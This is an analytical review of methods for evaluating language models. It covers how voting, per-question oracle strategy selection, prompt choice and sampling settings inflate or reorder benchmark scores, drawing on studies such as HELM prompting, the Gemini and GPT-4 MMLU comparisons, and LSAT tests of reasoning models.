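*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) measured selection loss directly on 181 questions that all its models had failed when sampling was almost deterministic. It drew five responses to each question with more varied sampling. In one result, a right answer appeared among the five for 33.2% of the questions, but voting over the same five returned it for only 23.2%. This is a selection loss of ten percentage points, although easier questions would probably show less.

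Weighting votes by the model's confidence hardly changes the result. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes had the same result in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

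Recovering the lost answers probably requires evidence beyond the votes and the model's confidence. Nitarach suggests running code to test each candidate against the problem's conditions, or substituting it back into the equations, but didn't try either. Such a check could let a right answer win with a single vote, provided it rejects the more popular wrong one.

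## Can the best strategy for each question be taken as the model's capability?

If different strategies solve different questions, a model that always used the right one would score higher than it does with any single prompt. Wang and colleagues estimated this score by choosing, for each question, the strategy with the highest accuracy. The estimate was substantially higher than the scores under fixed prompts. They concluded that models' default strategies aren't optimal, which would mean that the default score understates what a model can do.

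The estimate is flawed because it uses the answer key twice, once to choose the strategy and once to score it. A strategy can come out best on a question because it suits the question or just by chance, and the "best" score includes both cases.

### How luck raises the best score

Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under each of four strategies, so the choice of strategy makes no difference. An evaluator draws four responses per strategy. For any one strategy, the probabilities of at most 0, 1, 2 and 3 right responses are 1/16, 5/16, 11/16 and 15/16. The best strategy has at most *k* right responses only if all four strategies do, so each of these probabilities must be raised to the fourth power. Subtracting each result from the next gives the distribution for the best strategy:

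| Right responses under the best strategy | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 22.8% |
| 3 of 4 | 54.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 21.4% |
| 0 or 1 of 4 | 1.0% |

The average is 2.99 correct responses out of 4, or 75%. The evaluator would see a 25-point gain from choosing the best strategy, all of it due to luck.

With only one response per strategy, the best score is just pass@4 with a different prompt for each attempt:

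1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375

or about 94%. More responses reduce the inflation, but slowly. With eight per strategy, the best one would still average 68%.

The inflation comes entirely from questions the model gets right only some of the time. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions were coin flips like the one above, and the model always solved or always failed the rest, choosing the best of four strategies would add 5 points to the total score. Multiple-choice tests add another problem because guesses can be right. A model that guessed blindly on GPQA, answering once under each of four prompts, would get at least one right answer on 68% of the questions. This matters for Wang and colleagues' results because DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears to have answered each question only once per prompt.

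Zhang and colleagues published a similar estimate for their logic puzzles. Phi-4 solved 82.9% of TruthQuest puzzles with at least one of four strategy prompts, and 49.0% with the best single prompt. They took the gap as evidence of untapped potential, but they didn't test four responses to the same prompt. Phi-4 averaged about 47% across the four prompts. If it had a 47% chance on every puzzle, four independent attempts with the same prompt would include a right answer 92% of the time. Puzzles differ in difficulty, so the real figure for a repeated prompt would be lower than 92%, and it could be above or below 82.9%.

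Different strategies may also solve mostly the same questions. In *Reveree*, a 2026 test of AI agents on reverse-engineering challenges, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues compared four prompting strategies. Of the cases solved by at least one strategy, 72% were solved by all four and 10% by exactly one. These agents used tools over many turns, so the overlap could differ for ordinary benchmark questions.

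### Choosing on one set of responses and scoring on another

To avoid this false gain, evaluators can choose the best strategy for each question using one set of responses and score it on a fresh set. In the coin-flip example, the chosen strategy would average 75% on the first set and 50% on the second.

A real gain from choosing the best strategy for each question would also appear on new responses. Suppose strategy A is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% on the other half, while strategy B has the opposite pattern, so each averages 50%. If the evaluator chooses between them for each question using four responses per strategy, the chosen strategy averages 80% on those responses and 78% on new ones.

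The evaluator should also draw the same number of responses to the default prompt. With sixteen responses, for example, the evaluator can split them at random into four groups of four and treat each group as a separate strategy. Any advantage of the best group over the average group is then due to chance, and the strategy prompts have to show a larger advantage.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, applied this kind of test to five versions of a vision-language model, trained identically except for the random seed. Each version answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. The researchers measured the share of problems on which a version's success rate was at least 10%. Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to raise this share by 11.3 points over the best single version. But when they randomly redistributed each problem's results among the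 five versions, which removed any real differences, the average gap was still 9.6 points. When they instead chose the best version for each problem using eight of its responses and scored it on the other eight, the gap was 2.0 points.

The test can miss small advantages. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, it detected a significant difference only half the time. It did detect real specialists when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained versions of a model more heavily on different datasets. Anyone who applies the shuffling test to strategy prompts should use its second version, which allows for differences in overall accuracy, because direct answering is often less accurate overall.

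Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) described the same flaw a decade earlier, in comparisons of programs that solve logical formulas. Their paper, *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, showed that running each randomized program once per problem and recording the fastest time makes a collection of programs look better than it is, even if they are all copies of one program. They ran each program 50 times per problem and found that, on one set of problems, the usual method overestimated by about 15% the advantage of always choosing the best program for each problem. Most of the estimated advantage was real, because the programs had different strengths.

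Different language models can also have different strengths. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that choosing the best of nine models for each question gave 82.7% accuracy when each model answered once. The result was similar when a majority vote over ten responses decided whether each model was right, so luck in single responses explains little of that gap. One model under four prompts is a different case because its weights don't change.

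### Finding the best prompt for a whole benchmark

Even choosing the best prompt for a whole benchmark is often unreliable, though it should be much easier than choosing one for each question because there is more data. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models with 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU. The prompts differed in phrasing, reasoning guidance and output format. They drew five random subsets each of 50, 100 and 200 questions, and tested all 20 prompts on every subset.

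In each of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, between two and five different prompts came first across the five subsets. The most frequent winner came first in one to four subsets, and in 13 combinations it came first in at most two. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the best prompt changed because of the questions in each subset, not because of chance in the responses.

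Larger subsets made the overall rankings more stable but didn't reliably identify the best prompt. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, the average rank correlation between subsets rose from 0.28 with 50 questions to 0.60 with 200, but a different prompt still scored highest on each 200-question subset. Du and colleagues explain that poor prompts are easy to identify, but the good ones score too close together to tell apart.

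They also tried choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus a penalty for variation between subsets. On subsets left out of the selection, this method beat choosing by the average alone in six of 18 comparisons, did worse in four and tied in eight. The size of these effects may not carry over to other tests, because the GSM8K scores were strangely low. Qwen2.5-7B's selected prompts scored only 23% to 35%, while *Sample More, Reflect Less* reports about 90% for the same model, so formatting or length limits may have caused many of the errors.

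If 200 questions are too few to reliably identify the best prompt for a benchmark, four responses are very weak evidence about the best strategy for a single question.

### Can a model get the gain without the answer key?

Even when different strategies do suit different questions, a model has to choose the right one without seeing the answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes this point about systems that send each question to one of several models. It argues that a large gap shows that the right answers exist among the models' answers, but not that any rule applied beforehand can find them.

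Zhang and colleagues tried an easier version of the task. They ran all four strategy prompts and then chose among the finished answers, using majority voting, the model's confidence, a model that checked the reasoning, or a combination of these. The table shows the best result for each model and dataset, in percent.

| Model and puzzles | Best single prompt | Best selection without the key | At least one of four right |
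|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TruthQuest | 49.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B, TruthQuest | 63.4 | 74.1 | 90.1 |
| Phi-4, ZebraLogic | 27.3 | 28.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | 32.0 | 34.4 | 36.4 |

Selection recovered between 10% and 55% of the gap. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from whichever of six selection methods did best on the test itself. The gains also may not come from the strategies, since voting over four responses to one prompt might have done as well with the same compute.

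Choosing between just two answers can be difficult too. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) describes six rules for choosing between a direct answer and a reasoned one when the two disagree. None of the rules consistently recovered the gain available when the answer key is used to choose, and some lowered one model's accuracy by 6% to 10%.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) defends ideal selection as a measure of capability. Its analysis of 21 models and 16 benchmarks corrects for choosing the maximum of noisy scores. Choosing the best model for each question would cut the error rate of a benchmark's top model by 54%, and choosing among repeated responses as well would cut it by 82%. These figures are a useful upper limit on what better selection could achieve. But a model that produces a right answer and can't tell it from a wrong one hasn't solved the question in the way a benchmark score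 usually implies.

### Training a model to choose its strategy

Wang and colleagues tried to make models choose good strategies by themselves. Their training method has four steps:

1. For each of about 17,000 competition-level mathematics problems, the model writes eight responses under each of four prompts. Three ask for direct answering, reflection or exploration, and the fourth is called "adaptive".
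2. A program marks the responses by comparing their final answers with the known ones.
3. The method selects the prompt with the highest accuracy on that problem. If several tie, it takes the one that produced the shortest valid reasoning.
4. The model's weights change to make the right responses under the selected prompt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The instruction is hidden during this step, so that the model learns to respond in this way to the question alone.

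The trained model then takes the test with the default prompt and no answer key. The scores below are percentages before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 53.3 → 58.3 | 35.8 → 37.5 | 92.1 → 93.1 | 40.5 → 43.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.3 → 53.3 | 33.3 → 40.0 | 93.2 → 93.5 | 47.6 → 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.2 → 49.2 | 27.5 → 29.2 | 88.1 → 90.2 | 46.0 → 50.0 |
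| Qwen3-8B | 76.7 → 77.5 | 67.5 → 68.3 | 96.0 → 96.1 | 58.0 → 59.2 |

Many of the individual gains could be due to chance. For example, Qwen3-8B's gain on AIME 2024 is one more correct response out of 120. But all 16 scores rose, so the training almost certainly helped.

### Did the models learn to choose?

The trained models also had more practice at mathematics, which could raise their scores even if they learned nothing about choosing strategies. The right comparison is with a model that had the same training without the strategy prompts. Wang and colleagues ran such a comparison, but it included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which their main run left out. The table gives average scores on the two AIME exams and GPQA.

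| Training | Penalty | Nemotron 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| Full method | No | 46.3 | 47.1 |
| Full method | Yes | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| No strategy prompts | Yes | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| Strategy prompts, but no selection of the best | Yes | 43.1 | 46.5 |

Wang and colleagues credit the strategy prompts with gains of 5.3 points for Nemotron and 2.3 for DeepSeek, the differences between the second and fourth rows. When both runs include the penalty, the differences shrink to 2.9 and 0.4 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, even without counting variation between training runs. DeepSeek also did better without selecting the best strategy, although that selection is the central idea of the method. Nemotron's figures are also doubtful because some of them appear elsewhere in the paper as results of a different experiment.

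The missing comparison is training without either the strategy prompts or the penalty, ideally repeated with several random seeds.

DeepSeek's scores with fixed strategies suggest that much of its improvement from training was general. When a prompt told it which strategy to use, its accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points across the three strategy prompts and four benchmarks, compared with 3.1 points under the default prompt. With the direct-answer prompt on AIME 2025, it rose from 26.7% to 36.7%. If training had only taught it to choose a strategy, its accuracy with a fixed strategy should have stayed about the same.

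The models' use of strategies also changed little. Nemotron's use of exploration on AIME 2025 rose from 10.0% to 15.6%, and its use of reflection on AIME 2024 rose from 87.5% to 90.0%. Small changes in the totals could hide larger changes on individual questions, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether the models began to use the more successful strategy on each question.

The training method may explain why the shares barely moved. It rewards each response relative to the average of the eight responses under the same prompt, so the rewards and penalties add up to zero. As a result, training does little to reinforce anything the eight responses share, including the strategy. The choice of the best prompt is also noisy. If all four prompts had a 50% success rate on a problem, chance would decide which one was selected.

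Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, trained Qwen-7B-Instruct to name a reasoning style before answering, and compared this approach with five fixed styles on five benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% when trained on examples of the best style, slightly below the best fixed style's 54.0%. It averaged 58.8% when trained by reinforcement learning instead.

That is higher than the 55.2% the model would have averaged with the best fixed style for each benchmark. But the reinforcement learning also gave a bonus for right answers reached with newly invented styles, so the selector wasn't limited to the original five. More than half of its advantage over the 55.2% came from the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Its success there may reflect a better way of solving the puzzle rather than a better choice among the original styles.

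## Can a single default prompt rank models wrongly?

Ranking models by their scores on one prompt can mislead a capability evaluation, because the lower-scoring model may solve more of the questions with a different prompt. This can happen whenever the two models gain unequal amounts from the other prompt. It changes the order of the accuracy scores, whereas the choice of a direct-answer baseline changed which model seemed to gain more from chain-of-thought.

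### When two models change places

Suppose that model 1 leads model 2 by *D* points under the default prompt, and that a new prompt changes their scores by *g₁* and *g₂* points. Model 1's lead is then

D + g₁ − g₂

so model 2 overtakes it only if

g₂ − g₁ > D

Whether a prompt changes the ranking of two models depends on how much its effect differs between them and how close their scores were to begin with. If model 1 leads by one point, a prompt that adds ten points to both models keeps the order the same, but a prompt that adds two points to model 2 and nothing to model 1 reverses it. A prompt's average effect is therefore a poor guide to whether it will change a ranking.

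### Five prompts on the HELM benchmarks

The most direct test comes from Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They used seven benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford framework that gives every model the same prompt on each benchmark, and compared five prompting methods:

- **HELM baseline:** the standard instruction, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
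- **Zero-Shot Predict:** the same instruction in the template of DSPy, a software library for building prompts, still with no request for reasoning.
- **Zero-Shot CoT:** the DSPy template with a request to write out reasoning before the answer.
- **BFRS:** the same request, plus up to three worked examples chosen by random search.
- **MIPROv2:** the same request, with a search for both the examples and a better wording of the instruction.

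The first version of the study covered four models and found that their ranking changed on three of the seven benchmarks. The current version covers six models and finds changes on five. In both versions, the new ranking is based on each model's best score across the prompts.

MMLU-Pro gives the clearest example. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested without its reasoning mode, and OpenAI's o3 Mini, a reasoning model.

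| Prompt | MMLU-Pro: Claude | MMLU-Pro: o3 Mini | GPQA: Claude | GPQA: o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 76.3 | 77.1 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 77.7 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 79.7 | 76.2 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| BFRS | 80.1 | 76.5 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| MIPROv2 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 61.9 | 68.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini leads Claude by 0.8 points with the baseline prompt. Zero-Shot CoT raises Claude's score by 3.4 points and lowers o3 Mini's by 0.9, which puts Claude ahead by 3.5. Claude leads under all three prompts that ask for reasoning and trails o3 Mini under the two that don't.

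On GPQA, the baseline prompt hides a gap between the models instead of reversing their ranking. They score almost the same with the baseline, but o3 Mini leads by 5.0 points with Zero-Shot CoT and by 4.3 when each model gets its best prompt. Most of o3 Mini's improvement came from the template, since it gained 9.0 points under Zero-Shot Predict, which doesn't ask for reasoning.

The largest change in a gap between two models was on MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate medical values from patient notes. Claude trailed o3 Mini by 13 points with the baseline prompt, 21.0% to 34.0%, but led 35.3% to 34.7% when each had its best prompt.

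Unequal gains don't always change the models' order. On MedBullets, a set of medical exam questions, Zero-Shot CoT raised the six models' scores by between 0.3 and 10.7 points, but they kept the same order under all five prompts because the gaps between them were large enough. In the first version, the four models' averages over the seven benchmarks also kept the same order under every prompt. Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gained between 4.5 and 4.8 points from Zero-Shot CoT, so Gemini stayed ahead of GPT-4o despite a lead of only 0.4 points. o3 Mini stayed ahead of Claude, although its lead shrank from 6.1 points under the baseline to 3.4 with Zero-Shot CoT.

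### How much of the reordering is real?

Aali and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either way for each MMLU-Pro score. If the two models' errors were independent, the interval for the difference between their scores would be about 4 points either way, which is larger than o3 Mini's lead under the baseline and slightly larger than Claude's lead under Zero-Shot CoT. Both models answered the same questions, so the true interval is probably narrower, and a question-by-question comparison might show that Claude's lead is real. The agreement among the three reasoning prompts is only limited support, because they were all tested on the same 1,000 questions.

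Claude's final lead of 0.6 points on MedCalc-Bench is far too small to show that it is the better model. But the gap between the models changed by 13.6 points, and chance would explain a change of only about 6. The baseline was therefore a misleading measure of that gap, whichever model is better.

The finding that rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because six models form 15 pairs and a benchmark counts if even one pair changes order. If each benchmark had two pairs of equally accurate models and a new prompt only reshuffled their errors, each pair would change order half the time. At least one pair would then change order on three-quarters of the benchmarks, or about five of seven.

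Taking each model's best score also inflates the results, as choosing the best strategy per question does. BFRS and MIPROv2 chose their examples and instructions using questions outside the test, but the best of the five finished prompts was chosen by its test score. The inflation is largest for models whose scores vary most between prompts, so a model could overtake another just because its scores were less stable.

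The results also come from single runs at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the responses. But BFRS and MIPROv2 search for prompts randomly, so a second search might find a better or worse prompt. The confidence intervals account only for the random choice of test questions. MMLU-Pro with Zero-Shot CoT is a better example than the comparisons of best scores, even though its final gap is small, because it involves neither a random search nor picking the best score.

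### A change of order without a change of strategy

On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash under the HELM baseline (81.1% to 84.0%) but higher with the best prompts (90.7% to 84.2%). Changing the template was enough to reverse the ranking, even without asking for reasoning. Under Zero-Shot Predict, GPT-4o led by 84.6% to 77.3%. Its score was 3.5 points higher than under the baseline and Gemini's was 6.7 points lower, a combined change of 10.2 points, about twice what chance would explain.

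The scores are also suspiciously low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached only 83.3% with Zero-Shot CoT, while Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports 95.3% for GPT-4, an older model, with no examples in the prompt. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to be why models as strong as Claude and GPT-4o failed a sixth or more of these grade-school problems.

One possible cause is the limit on response length, which Aali and colleagues set below 200 tokens. A model asked to reason is more likely to reach this limit before it answers. o3 Mini reasons before it begins its visible response, so it would be less likely to reach the limit if only the visible part counted. It scored 93.6% under Zero-Shot Predict.

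Answer extraction is another possible cause. The benchmark scored answers by exact match, so a new template could change a model's score just by changing how the model formats its answers. No one seems to have tested either explanation, though it would be simple to rerun the benchmark with a longer limit and more lenient scoring. Until then, the GSM8K result shows that a prompt can change how models rank by score, but not that it changes how they rank by arithmetic ability.

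To separate the effect of reasoning from that of the template, Aali and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on MedCalc-Bench. They kept the instructions and examples the same and only added or removed the request for reasoning. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without the request and 26.8% with it, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 8.7% and 21.7%. Qwen therefore gained about six points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o stayed ahead because its original lead was 11 points, but a lead half that size would have disappeared.

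### Four strategies, two small models

In the scores that Wang and colleagues published, the order of the models also changes with the strategy prompt. The table shows Nemotron 1.5B's lead over the larger DeepSeek 7B in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that Nemotron was behind.

| Prompt | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +5.0 | −1.1 | −7.1 |
| Reflection and verification | −2.5 | −0.4 | −6.3 |
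| Multi-solution exploration | +6.7 | +1.4 | −8.9 |
| Direct answering | −1.6 | +2.0 | −5.5 |

On AIME 2024, the smaller model scores higher than the larger one under the default and exploration prompts but lower under the other two. An evaluator could therefore honestly report either ranking, depending on the prompt. But all four gaps are small enough to be noise, since the largest is about 1.5 standard errors.

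MATH-500 gives somewhat better evidence because it has 500 questions. Switching from the default prompt to the direct-answer prompt lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek, the larger model, by 3.1 points more than Nemotron's, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. This is one of a dozen such comparisons in the main results, so it needs replication. On GPQA, DeepSeek leads by at least 5.5 points under every prompt.

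### Other settings that change the order

An evaluator needs to know how often model rankings change when the prompt stays the same before attributing a change in ranking to the prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks, varying one part of the set-up at a time. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between random seeds. They warn that this makes rankings unstable, especially where several models score around 30%.

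Rankings based on a single run can be unstable. Suppose that two models would average 30% and 33% on the AIME over unlimited runs, and that each model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, which is typical of such results. With one run each, the weaker model would score higher about 34% of the time. With ten runs each, its average would be higher about 9% of the time.

Sampling settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points across the models and benchmarks, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the more probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. The best values differed between models, so one shared setting can favour a model, just as one shared prompt can. OpenRS-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 also varied by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, even when averaged over several seeds.

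Prompt format also changed accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a mathematics prompt, the bare question in the model's chat template, and the bare question with no template. A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Models trained to follow instructions did best with the mathematics prompt and worst with no template, but these losses of accuracy did not clearly change the models' order. Some models without that training may do better with no template, so removing it could change how the two kinds of model compare.

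These sources of variation have already affected published rankings. OpenRS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the DeepSeek model they started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran both models under the same conditions, with ten seeds each, the gain nearly disappeared on AIME 2024, where Open-RS1 scored 28.9% and the original model 28.7%. On AIME 2025, the original was ahead by a point.

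### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in December 2023

The best-known change of order involved a benchmark large enough to make chance unimportant. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had become the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, with 90.0% against an estimated 89.8% for people. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives several comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, all in percent:

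| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| One answer without chain-of-thought | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Majority vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Vote with a fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Gemini leads only in the last row, where the method samples 32 chains of thought and takes the most common answer if enough of them agree. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives without chain-of-thought. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions outside the test. Compared with the score from majority voting alone, this fallback added 5 points for Gemini and almost nothing for GPT-4.

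Switching from the five-example prompt to the vote with a fallback raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9. The difference of 5.4 points is twice GPT-4's original lead of 2.7, so the models changed order. Gaps of this size are well beyond sampling error because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions.

GPT-4's scores may not all come from the same model version or settings, because OpenAI reported the score with five examples and Google measured the others. This problem is mostly absent from the last three rows, and GPT-4 still leads in two of them. Sampling and voting changed along with the prompt, so the comparison shows the effect of a whole prompting method rather than of one instruction.

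Microsoft responded that month by testing GPT-4 with Medprompt, a more elaborate method first developed for medical questions. Medprompt combines selected examples, chain-of-thought and voting. It raised GPT-4's score from 86.4% to 89.1% with five model calls per question, and to 89.6% with twenty. An extended version, which also used simpler prompts and the model's confidence in each answer, reached 90.10%, compared with Gemini's 90.04%. That lead of 0.06 points is about eight questions, which is too small to show which model was better.

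Microsoft's comparison of GPT-4 and Gemini on MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from, shows how much a result can depend on whose prompt is used. Google had given both models four examples and found Gemini ahead by 53.2% to 52.9%. Microsoft gave GPT-4 no examples, measured 68.4%, and compared this with Google's 53.2% for Gemini. Gemini might also have scored higher without the examples, so the 15-point gap isn't a comparison on equal terms.

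### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each?

The usual argument for a uniform prompt is that it gives every model the same test. No developer can gain an advantage by spending more time on prompts, and other evaluators can repeat the result. Scores from a uniform prompt may also be closer to what ordinary users get. Liang and colleagues, who introduced HELM in 2022, chose simple, general prompts partly to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations", according to Aali and colleagues.

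But giving every model the same prompt isn't always fair. In *From Medprompt to o1*, worked examples lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although they were part of the method that had helped GPT-4. A uniform prompt with examples would put o1-preview at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability to solve the problems.

Evaluators also can't always give every model exactly the same prompt. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that the HELM team had to vary its MMLU prompts between models. Claude 2, for example, returned an error unless the prompt was in Anthropic's own conversation format.

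Aali and colleagues argue for using a separate prompt for each model, because a capability comparison should show what each model can do when used well. Companies that build products usually adapt their prompts to the model too. Hochlehnert and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators tune sampling settings for each model and then keep them fixed across benchmarks.

The ranking may end up measuring the effort and luck of whoever chose the prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied this in *One prompt is not enough* (2026), using embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification. A major leaderboard for these models lets developers supply their own prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 plausible prompts per dataset, and recalculated the ranking under different choices of prompt.

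When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model used its best prompts and all the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, including the model that ranked last with default prompts. The second case is extreme and wouldn't occur on an ordinary leaderboard, since each developer controls only one model's prompts. The first can happen without any dishonesty, because a developer only has to report the prompt that worked best during development.

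Most of the models' published scores were above the middle of the range that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen measured. But for some models and tasks, the default prompt was among the worst, so published scores can also be too low. The models had at most 0.6 billion parameters and didn't generate text, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to reasoning benchmarks. The incentive applies to any leaderboard that accepts developers' own prompts.

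Testing every model with the same prompt shows which one does better with that prompt, which is enough for someone who intends to use it. To compare capabilities, it makes more sense to search for each model's prompt with the same procedure, budget and practice questions, and then test the chosen prompt on new questions. BFRS and MIPROv2 come close to this, because they search in the same way for each model. Even an equal search can favour one model if the prompts it considers suit that model better.

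## Do strategy prompts still matter for models trained to reason?

In most tests, strategy prompts change a reasoning model's accuracy by a few points at most, less than they do for other models. The reasoning mode usually has a much larger effect, so an evaluator can now gain more by choosing its setting well than by refining the prompt's wording.

### Why the effect might shrink or persist

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching right answers. If responses that check their work or try a second approach succeed more often, training makes them more common, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. An instruction to verify then has little left to change. Nemotron 1.5B, for example, already reflected in 87.5% of its default responses on AIME 2024. If an instruction raised that to 100%, and reflection improved accuracy by 10 points in the responses that switched, the overall score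 would rise by

(1 − 0.875) × 10 = 1.25 points

which is too small to detect on a 30-question exam. An instruction not to reflect could change the other 87.5% of responses, which may be why direct answering was the only instruction with a consistent effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The reasoning habits a model learns in training may not suit every question. The model may check a simple sum three times, or persist with algebra on a problem that needs a diagram. A prompt could correct this if someone knew which strategy each question needed. When a prompt makes no difference, the result is hard to interpret because the model may already use the strategy, it may ignore the instruction, or the strategy may not affect its accuracy.

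### Telling reasoning models to think step by step

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with other models. Each model answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times with each of two prompts: "Think step by step." and "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The table shows how much higher accuracy was with the step-by-step prompt.

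| Model | Type | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Other | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Other | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Other | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

With 4,950 responses per prompt, random variation in the responses gives each difference a standard error of at most about 1 point. The 3-point differences are therefore probably real for these questions, but they may not hold for other questions.

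The results for reasoning models compare the two instructions only with each other, so they don't show whether either one beats a default prompt. The models probably still reasoned when told to answer directly. Step-by-step requests took 10 to 20 seconds longer, an increase of 20% to 80%, so the direct requests must have taken at least 12 seconds. A model that wrote only a short answer would normally finish much sooner.

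Reliability can change more than average accuracy does. The step-by-step prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy by only 3.3 points, but it lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly all 25 times by 13.1 points. This can happen because small differences in accuracy compound over repeated attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, compared with 36% for a model that is right 96% of the time.

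### Large changes on single questions

Two other Wharton reports tested prompts unrelated to reasoning strategy. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues added threats, offers of money and other appeals to questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Average scores mostly changed little. The score of the reasoning model, o4-mini, differed significantly from its baseline in only one of 16 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's differed in nine.

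Accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would gain. Many of these changes may be due to chance. With 25 responses per prompt, the difference between two prompts on a question the model gets right half the time has a standard error of 14 points. Eight prompts, five models and 198 GPQA questions make 7,920 comparisons. Even if only a tenth of them involved such questions, chance alone should produce several gains of 36 points.

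*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, with 100 responses per question from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Replacing "Please" with "I order you to" changed accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, in both directions, but the changes cancelled out over the whole benchmark. The largest changes are too big to be explained by chance variation between responses. However, the models ran at temperature 0, where a model almost always gives the answer it rates most probable. When two answers are almost equally probable, a slight change in wording can therefore switch nearly all the responses from one to the other. So a large change on one question doesn't show that the prompt suits that kind of question.

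### The LSAT study

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past LSATs, the US law school admission test. Ku used three prompts. The minimal prompt asked for the answer. The structured prompt assigned the role of an expert instructor and told the model to identify premises and conclusions, eliminate each wrong option and confirm its choice. The third prompt asked for only the letter of the correct answer. Ku also switched off the thinking phase, the reasoning that a model writes before its visible response, in the two models that allowed it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

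| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | – |
| DeepSeek 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | – |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | – |

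Accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts for any of the eight models. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed statistically that any difference was smaller than 2 points. The larger models scored too close to the maximum to gain much, but the letter-only prompt could have lowered their accuracy and didn't. Memorization is unlikely to be the main reason the prompts made so little difference. The tests are old enough to be in the training data, but the larger models did about as well on a 77-question test released after their training data ended.

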